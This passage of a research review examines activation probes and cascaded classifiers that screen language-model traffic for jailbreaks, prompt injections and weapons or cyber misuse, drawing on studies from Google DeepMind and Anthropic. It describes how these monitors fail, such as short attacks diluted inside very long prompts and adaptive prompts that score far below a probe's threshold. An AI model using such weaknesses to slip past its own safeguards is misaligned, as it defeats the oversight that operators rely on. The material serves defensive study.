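If a detector relies on signs of the dataset, an obvious remedy is to hide those signs or give large datasets less influence. Fomin tried seven such methods, six on Llama and one on Gemma:

| Method | Change in accuracy on left-out datasets |
|---|---|
| Train a network on features that a second network cannot use to name the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Remove 16 directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 points |
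| Give every dataset equal total weight | −1.0 points |
| Reduce the weight of large datasets less strongly | −0.5 points |
| Balance the attack categories | −0.8 points |
| Balance malicious and harmless samples | between −0.1 and 0 points |
| Remove the shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 points |

The second method's failure is the most informative. The method removes 16 directions chosen because they distinguish the datasets, using the same operation that removes a refusal direction. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by 0.02 points, but removing the chosen ones raised it by 21.4 points on LLMail and lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent. The directions that identify a dataset apparently also carry information about attacks, so a designer cannot delete them without losing some of that information.

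In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended a 29-token instruction to the user's message, asking the model to begin its answer by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activation at the end of this instruction, and the operator then discards the instruction so that it does not affect the reply. As with the question that Cunningham and colleagues appended, the extra computation matters mainly for short prompts.

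David and Fomin again left out one dataset at a time, and compared each dataset's attacks with the same pool of harmless inputs. These are the averages over nine datasets that contain attacks, without and with the instruction:

| Model | AUROC | Attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.897 → 0.936 | 31% → 51% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.942 → 0.947 | 30% → 35% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.917 → 0.949 | 18% → 42% |

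This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that models recognise harmful requests when asked to. However, telling the model to classify the input as "A" or "B", without explaining the labels, improved the AUROC almost as much as using meaningful labels. David and Fomin therefore do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself. The meaningless labels were much worse at strict thresholds. On Llama, they lowered the share of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate by 8 points, while the meaningful labels raised it by 20.

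On Gemma, the classification instruction also made different attacks look more alike. When a difference-of-means direction was computed separately for each source of attacks, the average cosine similarity between these directions rose from 0.18 without the instruction to 0.90 with it. A direction computed from all sources but one then separated the missing source from harmless inputs with an AUROC of about 0.93, up from 0.74. But adding any text raised this AUROC nearly as much, and on Llama and Qwen the directions already transferred well without the instruction.

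Even with the instruction, the probes missed about half or more of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate, and they caught almost none in some datasets. On Mosscap's password attacks, the Gemma probe caught 4% and the Qwen probe caught 0.5%, down from 15% for Qwen without the instruction. David and Fomin present the method as an improvement, not a complete solution. They tested only chat prompts, so its effect on long agent transcripts is unknown.

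### Leaving out a whole category

Leaving out one dataset can test a probe on a new attack type as well as a new dataset. This happened when Fomin left out Mosscap, because the training data had no other collection of password attacks. When he left out AdvBench, the probe could still learn about plain harmful requests from HarmBench.

An appendix to the study therefore leaves out whole categories. It gives these accuracies for Llama:

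| Category | One dataset left out | Whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect prompt injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless inputs | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The pooled AUROC fell by a further 2.8 points when the other datasets in the same category were also left out of training. Most of the loss in accuracy was on plain harmful requests, because AdvBench and HarmBench have similar activations and training on one helps the probe recognise the other. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, training on the other datasets in the same category had hardly helped. Accuracy on LLMail rose by 9.9 points when the other two indirect-injection datasets were also left out.

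Two datasets with the same label can therefore differ as much to a probe as two kinds of attack, so it is risky to assume that a detector trained on some indirect injections will catch others. For the same reason, the three remaining categories in Fomin's test do not cleanly measure how much harder it is to detect a new type of attack than a known type from a new dataset.

### Harmless inputs from a new source

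Detectors can have as much trouble with new harmless data as with new attacks, as LCF did with e-mails. Fomin's probe flagged 0.8% of the e-mails in the official Enron test set when it had been trained on other Enron e-mails, and 17.4% of the Enron collection when it had not.

Tehabsim and colleagues measured the same effect on a detector's threshold. They set the threshold of MTK, the detector that ranks a prompt's nearest neighbours at each layer, to flag 5% of the instructions in Dolly. At the same threshold, MTK flagged between 12% and 27% of the prompts in ToxicChat, which come from real users, depending on the model. A linear probe on Llama 2 with the same 5% target flagged about 20%. At that rate, a service that received a million harmless requests would have about 200,000 false alarms instead of the expected 50,000.

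The detection rates in the previous section avoid this problem because Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold on real traffic. But changing the threshold cannot fix a probe that ranks harmless inputs above attacks, as many of Wang and colleagues' probes did on HarmBench.

### Comparison with text-based filters

The relevant alternative to a probe is often a filter that reads only text, and such filters also make many errors on this material. Fomin compared the Llama probe with three of them. Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier for jailbreaks and injections, Llama Guard 3 is a larger one for harmful conversations, and the third is Llama 3.1 8B itself, with an instruction to judge whether the input is safe. For each comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold to give the same false positive rate as the filter on harmless datasets. The probe had never trained on the dataset it was judging.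 The table shows the share of attacks caught:

| False positive rate | Detector | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Agentic attacks | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | not tested | 100% |
| 0.4% | Probe | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 24.3% | 11.5% |
| 3.0% | Llama Guard 3 | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | not tested | 15.2% |
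| 3.0% | Probe | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 87.9% | 54.1% |
| 4.4% | Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 21.5% | 31.8% |
| 4.4% | Probe | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 94.5% | 63.4% |

At false positive rates of 3% and 4.4%, the probe caught more than twice as many indirect injections as Llama Guard and about nine times as many as the judge. It also scored 73 points higher than the judge on agentic attacks, which hide instructions in the output of an agent's tools. That comparison excludes Prompt Guard and Llama Guard because they cannot process tool descriptions.

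At the strictest threshold, a rate of 0.4%, the probe caught 20.5% of indirect attacks and Prompt Guard caught 37.3%, although Fomin writes in the summary that the probe leads all three filters on these attacks at matched rates. The probe's advantage on agentic attacks also depends on the model, since those attacks come from InjecAgent and the probe for Qwen 3.5 2B missed every attack in that dataset.

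The judge's results depended heavily on how Fomin worded its instructions. In a separate test on indirect injections, adding three examples raised the share of attacks it caught from 11.0% to 46.0%, with a false positive rate of 3.5%. The probe caught 68.2% at about the same false positive rate. When told to act as a security analyst, the judge caught 93.0% but also flagged 18.9% of harmless inputs, including 91.1% of the harmless e-mails in BIPIA.

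These comparisons do not show how much of the probe's advantage comes from its access to activations. The probe was trained on other collections of injections, whereas Llama Guard was built for a different task. To isolate the effect of access to activations, researchers would have to train a text classifier on the same datasets, holding out the same ones in turn.

### An attacker who adapts

None of the tests with left-out datasets involves someone trying to defeat the detector. Fomin says these tests measure a fixed change in the data, and that a probe that scores similarly on the two kinds of test may still be vulnerable to an attack designed to evade it.

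In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe on one of the model's middle layers separated ordinary harmful and harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.933. It blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts, but none of 300 prompts that attackers had adapted to the defence. The adapted prompts scored 66.4 points lower on average than the plain ones. The highest score among them was −10.5, well below the probe's threshold of −5.2, so a slightly lower threshold would not have caught any of them. A second probe, on an earlier layer, also blocked none of the adapted prompts.

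More varied training data may remove some shortcuts that an attacker could exploit, but the attacker can then search for weaknesses in the new probe. NeuroArmor's gate and MTK resisted adaptive attacks better, although their own designers ran those tests.

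## What did it take to put activation monitors into commercial models?

In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published a description of a probe that monitors a commercial model. Google DeepMind's probe screens prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests that would help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's probe screens conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both companies had access to the activations because they run their own models. The hard part was building a probe that worked on real traffic, including very long prompts, without causing too many refusals of harmless requests.

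### Short attacks in long prompts

Harmful cyber prompts are hard to detect because they resemble questions from people who defend computer systems, and even some ordinary programming requests. An attacker can also hide a short harmful request in a huge amount of harmless code, because Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained on about 3,200 examples, none of them long, and tested on prompts of up to 1.04 million tokens.

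The probes read every token's activation at a layer halfway through the model. Each token gets a score, and the designer has to choose a rule for combining these scores into one for the whole prompt. The simplest rule, mean pooling, takes the average:

score of prompt = sum of token scores ÷ number of tokens

Suppose that attack tokens score 5, harmless tokens score −1, and the probe flags any prompt whose average score is above 0. A prompt with 100 tokens of each kind averages (500 − 100) ÷ 200 = 2, so the probe flags it. If the same 100 attack tokens are in a prompt with 900,000 harmless ones, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt, so the probe misses the attack.

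An attention probe instead takes a weighted average and learns which tokens to weight more heavily. This helps, but the weights must still add up to 1 across the whole prompt. If each attack token gets 148 times the weight of a harmless one, the 100 attack tokens have 99% of the weight in the short prompt but only 1.6% in the long one, so the long prompt scores −0.90. In the paper's results, the attention probe missed 87.9% of attacks in long prompts and flagged no harmless long prompts, which contradicts the statement in its text that attention probes flag too many long prompts.

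Taking the highest token score would avoid dilution, but a long prompt has more harmless tokens that could score high by accident. If one harmless token in a million scored that high, the probe would wrongly flag 0.1% of prompts with 1,000 tokens and 59% of prompts with 900,000. One probe that used the highest single-token scores flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected averages the scores within every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average:

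window score = sum over the window of (weight × token score) ÷ sum over the window of weights

prompt score = highest window score

In the example, a window of ten attack tokens scores 5 however long the prompt is. A single harmless token that scored 5 by accident would not trigger an alarm, because with equal weights its window would average (5 − 9) ÷ 10 = −0.4. McKenzie and colleagues had already used the maximum over windows in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), and the Gemini team added the attention weights.

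The team trained each design 100 times from different random starting weights and kept the version with the lowest error on a separate set of prompts. This lowered the typical design's final error by only 0.3 percentage points compared with an average run, while switching from the mean linear probe to the best design lowered error by 3.9 points. The team also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, to try about 2,500 designs. It too arrived at designs that take a maximum over tokens, and the best of them performed about as well as the window probe.

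### What the probes caught and missed

The table shows the share of attacks that four probes missed and the results of asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge each prompt. The moving-average probe uses the rule from Anthropic's 2025 study of monitors that need little compute.

| Attacks missed | Mean linear probe | Moving-average linear probe | Attention probe | Window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
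| Short attacks | 13.7% | 11.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts | 99.1% | 1.7% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.3% | 5.4% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Automated red-teaming | 47.6% | 14.2% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The moving-average probe looks best until its false alarms are counted:

| Harmless prompts flagged | Mean linear probe | Moving-average linear probe | Attention probe | Window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
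|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short coding prompts | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long coding prompts | 0.5% | 13.6% | 0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short security questions | 11.4% | 16.8% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Multi-turn security conversations | 8.2% | 75.4% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

The percentages in the last row match a set of only 61 conversations, so the window probe flagged 7 and Flash flagged 12. That difference is too small to show which is better.

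The window probe's result on known jailbreaks is good evidence of transfer, because the training data contained no jailbreaks. It also shows that a probe's design can matter as much as its data. More complex classifiers did not help in the earlier tests that left out whole datasets, but those probes read only one token, so they had no scores to combine. Here, replacing the mean with a moving average cut a linear probe's miss rate on jailbreaks from 70.5% to 3.0%. The mean probe may therefore have detected the harmful request in many of these prompts but had its score diluted by the jailbreak text.

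The comparison probably makes linear probes look worse than they are, because Kramár and colleagues tuned their training procedure for larger probes. On a group of public datasets, their linear probe had a typical AUROC of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression, also a linear classifier, reached 0.94 in earlier work.

The window probe did worst on multi-turn attacks and on the automated red-teaming prompts, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to disguise harmful requests. It missed about twice as many of each as Flash did. The training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks, so more examples might help with those. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. They cite *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed that attackers can get past most existing defences if they know which defence they face.

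### Combining nine tests into one score

To rank the detectors, the team combined the nine error rates into a weighted average:

weighted error = sum of (weight × error rate) ÷ sum of weights

The paper's formula gives false alarms on ordinary coding prompts a weight of 50, false alarms on harmless security prompts a weight of 2, and missed attacks a weight of 5. One extra percentage point of false alarms on short coding prompts therefore counts as much as ten extra points of missed multi-turn attacks. The team chose these weights because attacks are rare and it wanted ordinary users to see almost no false alarms. It also used the formula, on a separate set of prompts, to set each probe's threshold.

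These are the weighted errors on the test data:

| Detector | Weighted error |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% |
| Window probe, using the highest single-token scores after training | 2.50% |
| Window probe | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% |
| Mean linear probe | 6.18% |

In the fourth version of their paper, Kramár and colleagues still write that the probe with an error of 2.50% outperforms all the language models, but their table shows that it beat only Flash Lite.

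The published errors also do not match the published weights. Giving missed attacks a weight of 2 instead of 5 reproduces the published errors almost exactly. With a weight of 5, Flash's error would be 3.1% and the window probe's 4.2%, so Flash has the lower error with either weight.

The probes beat the language models only if missed attacks count for even less. In an appendix, the team gives missed attacks a weight of 1 and resets the thresholds. The window probe's error is then 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. But at that threshold it misses 39% of multi-turn attacks and 70% of the automated red-teaming prompts. The team had used these weights earlier in the project but abandoned them because the probes missed so many attacks. Whether a probe is as good as a language model therefore depends largely on how an operator weighs a missed attack against a false alarm.

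### Sending doubtful prompts to a language model

With a false positive rate of 0.7% on short coding prompts, the window probe would raise 7,000 false alarms per million such requests. An operator can reduce them by having a language model check doubtful cases. The Gemini team's cascade passes prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to Flash.

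To choose the thresholds, the team starts with a system that sends every prompt to Flash. It then lets the probe decide the prompts with the lowest and highest scores, working inwards from both ends. At each step, it moves whichever threshold saves calls to Flash with the least added error. The error may fall, because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. An operator with a fixed budget could also switch at random between two pairs of thresholds, but Kramár and colleagues warn that an attacker could then resend a prompt until it got through.

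The probe costs over 10,000 times less to run than a language-model classifier. The cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. That cost would correspond to sending about 2% of prompts to Flash, if those prompts were of average length. For the setting with the lowest error, the paper says in one place that 8% of prompts went to Flash and in another that about 3% did. The confidence intervals overlap for most settings, so the cost saving is much better established than the improvement in accuracy.

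Like the cascades in Anthropic's 2025 study, this one gives no protection against an attack that gets a very low score from the probe.

Avoiding long prompts during training also saved money. An attention probe that the team trained on long prompts missed only 1.3% of the attacks in them and had a weighted error of 2.38%, slightly better than the window probe, but training it cost 22 times as much. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, one layer's activations for a million tokens take up about 8 GB at two bytes per number. The activations for a large set of long prompts therefore don't fit in the training chips' memory, so the team had to build software to move them in and out during training.

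For short prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend computing the activations once and saving them to disk, which makes it quick to try many designs. They note that Anthropic instead recomputes activations during training. Its probe reads many layers, so saving the activations would take many times the storage.

Google DeepMind says these findings informed the probes it has since deployed in versions of Gemini available to users. The error rates above come from test sets, so they do not measure how well the deployed probes perform.

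### How Anthropic arrived at a probe

Anthropic started with separate text classifiers for prompts and replies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as the 2025 study of low-compute monitors, describes how Anthropic replaced this system in three steps.

The first step was the combined classifier for prompts and replies, which the team calls an exchange classifier. It needed 50% more computation. The team then put a smaller language model in front of it, which screened every exchange and passed on about 10% of them. The smaller model needs about a third as much computation as the classifier. If running the classifier on every exchange costs 1, the cascade costs

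1/3 + 10% × 1 = 0.43

The smaller model accounts for 77% of this total, so reducing the classifier's computation would have saved little. The team replaced the smaller model with a linear probe on Claude's own activations, which adds almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, so the total falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the previous figure.

The table compares the four systems. The computation is relative to the original pair of classifiers, and the refusal rate is the share of requests that each system would refuse in ordinary traffic:

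| System | Relative computation | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's claim of a 40-fold reduction in compute compares the final system with the exchange classifier (150 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 43), an intermediate step that used the most compute of the four systems. Compared with the original pair, the reduction is about 29-fold (100 ÷ 3.5). The probe accounts for only part of the reduction, because a newer version of the classifier and other software improvements cut compute threefold without it.

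Operators will find it more useful to know how much the defence adds to the cost of running the protected model. Anthropic reports that this overhead fell from 23.7% for its first published system to about 1%. The two sets of figures agree, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. The 1% assumes that the protected model is Claude Opus 4, and the same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of a smaller model.

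### Training a probe to read an unfinished reply

Anthropic's probe has to work while Claude is still writing, so it scores every token of the prompt and the reply. It is linear, but it reads the activations of all layers at once. Each training example has only one label for the whole exchange, which doesn't show where the harmful part begins, so Cunningham and colleagues changed the usual training procedure in two ways.

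The first change, logit smoothing, averages the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens. These scores are logits, which can be converted to probabilities, and a positive logit means an estimated probability of harm above 50%. If one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2, the average is (8 − 30) ÷ 16 = −1.4, so a single unusual token does not count as harmful. If all 16 score 3, the average is 3. Once the probe is in use, the team replaces this average with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

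The second change gives most weight in training to the places where the probe is most confident of harm. Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the probe's scores are. The loss for an exchange is a weighted average of the losses at its tokens, with

weight of a token = *e*^(smoothed score) ÷ sum of *e*^(smoothed score) over all tokens

Suppose that an exchange has three smoothed scores: −3, −3 and 3. If it starts with innocent questions and ends with dangerous instructions, these scores are right at every point. If the whole exchange is harmless, the last score is a false alarm. The table shows the loss in each case:

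| Exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with Anthropic's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful at the end | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Harmless throughout | 1.05 | 3.03 |

With equal weights, training would penalise the correct scores more than the false alarm, because the innocent opening is also labelled "harmful". With Anthropic's weights, the last token has 99.5% of the total weight, so the probe can give the opening a low score with almost no penalty. These weights also penalise a confident false alarm very heavily, which suits a system where one alarm is enough to stop a reply.

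The team tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to jailbreak Claude, none of whom had contributed exchanges to the training data. The probe with both changes did best, and the probe with neither did worst. Reading all layers lowered the attack success rate to about 1.4%, and reading fewer layers always gave a higher rate. The true rate may be higher, because the team counted an attack as stopped if the probe raised an alarm at any point in the reply, even after some harmful text had appeared. The team also cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the results do not show how well the probe works on the very long prompts that caused trouble for Gemini's probes.

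With every detector set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats, the probe nearly matched a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and did better than the smaller language model it would later replace. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which would make it a poor defence on its own.

### Combining the probe with a classifier

When the probe passes an exchange on, the final decision depends on both detectors:

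final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

If the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −1, the result is 0.65. The combination stopped more attacks than either detector alone. It also did better than a pair of text classifiers, even though both were language models that used far more computation. The probe and the classifier agreed less about how to rank the attacks than the two text classifiers did, so one was more likely to catch what the other missed. The team chose the best mix for each pair on the same attacks that it used for testing, which somewhat inflates the results for all the combinations, but equal weights gave nearly the same result for the probe and classifier.

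Anthropic then ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, scoring exchanges without blocking any. The probe would pass on about 55,000 of every million requests as suspicious, so it would have been unusable if it had refused them all.

The whole system flagged 0.05% of requests, including any real attacks. The first system flagged 0.38%, but most of the improvement came before the probe, since the version of the old design in the table above already had a rate of 0.073%. The probe's system refused slightly more than the two systems immediately before it, and its main benefit was its lower cost.

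### What 1,700 hours of testing can show

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack each system, giving them eight questions about weapons and asking them to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on many questions. Anthropic called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions. An attack succeeded on a question if the answer met at least half as many of the grading criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards.

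| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Small language model, then classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one vulnerability they found took 30 hours, and no attack obtained sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

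Cunningham and colleagues describe the final system as the most robust of the four, but a single vulnerability is too little evidence to establish that. If the system had been as easy to attack as the original pair of classifiers, the testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. At the rate for the two intermediate systems, they would have found one or none almost half the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments during the project. The final system uses much less compute, and the tests support the claim that it is roughly as robust as its predecessors better than the claim that it is more robust.

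The system with the small language model is another reason for caution. Paid testers also found no universal jailbreak that worked on all its questions, but experts outside the bounty programme later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

These tests are still more demanding than most of those in earlier sections, because people attacked the finished system directly and could change their approach when an attempt failed. But the success rates can't be compared with those in earlier sections, because Anthropic's main measure excludes attacks that obtain only one dangerous answer, which an ordinary attack success rate would count.

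### Use in later models

A cascade can start with a classifier other than a probe. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar two-stage system at OpenAI, in which a fast classifier flags content about biology and a second one, which uses more compute, examines the flagged content. Anthropic's probe checks for signs of a harmful exchange rather than for a topic, so it can let most ordinary biology questions through without a second check.

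Some evidence from mid-2026 suggests that Anthropic now uses probes against cyber misuse as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, lists real-time classifiers among the protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. It says the model's cyber safeguards are the same as Claude Fable 5's, except that they now let users search source code for vulnerabilities. They still block searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, describes these cyber safeguards as a probe that screens the activations of all traffic and sends flagged conversations to a language-model classifier. If that second-hand description is right, Anthropic has extended the design from weapons to cyber misuse, which Google DeepMind's probes also cover.

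False alarms are probably harder to avoid there. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that Anthropic's safety classifiers triggered in 5% of cases on FrontierBench, a test of the model's abilities, down from 42%. The lower figure is still a hundred times the 0.05% that Anthropic measured on Sonnet 4.5's traffic, although the two figures cover different safeguards and different kinds of request. Part of the drop may come from the decision to allow searches of source code, which would reduce alarms without making the detector more accurate.
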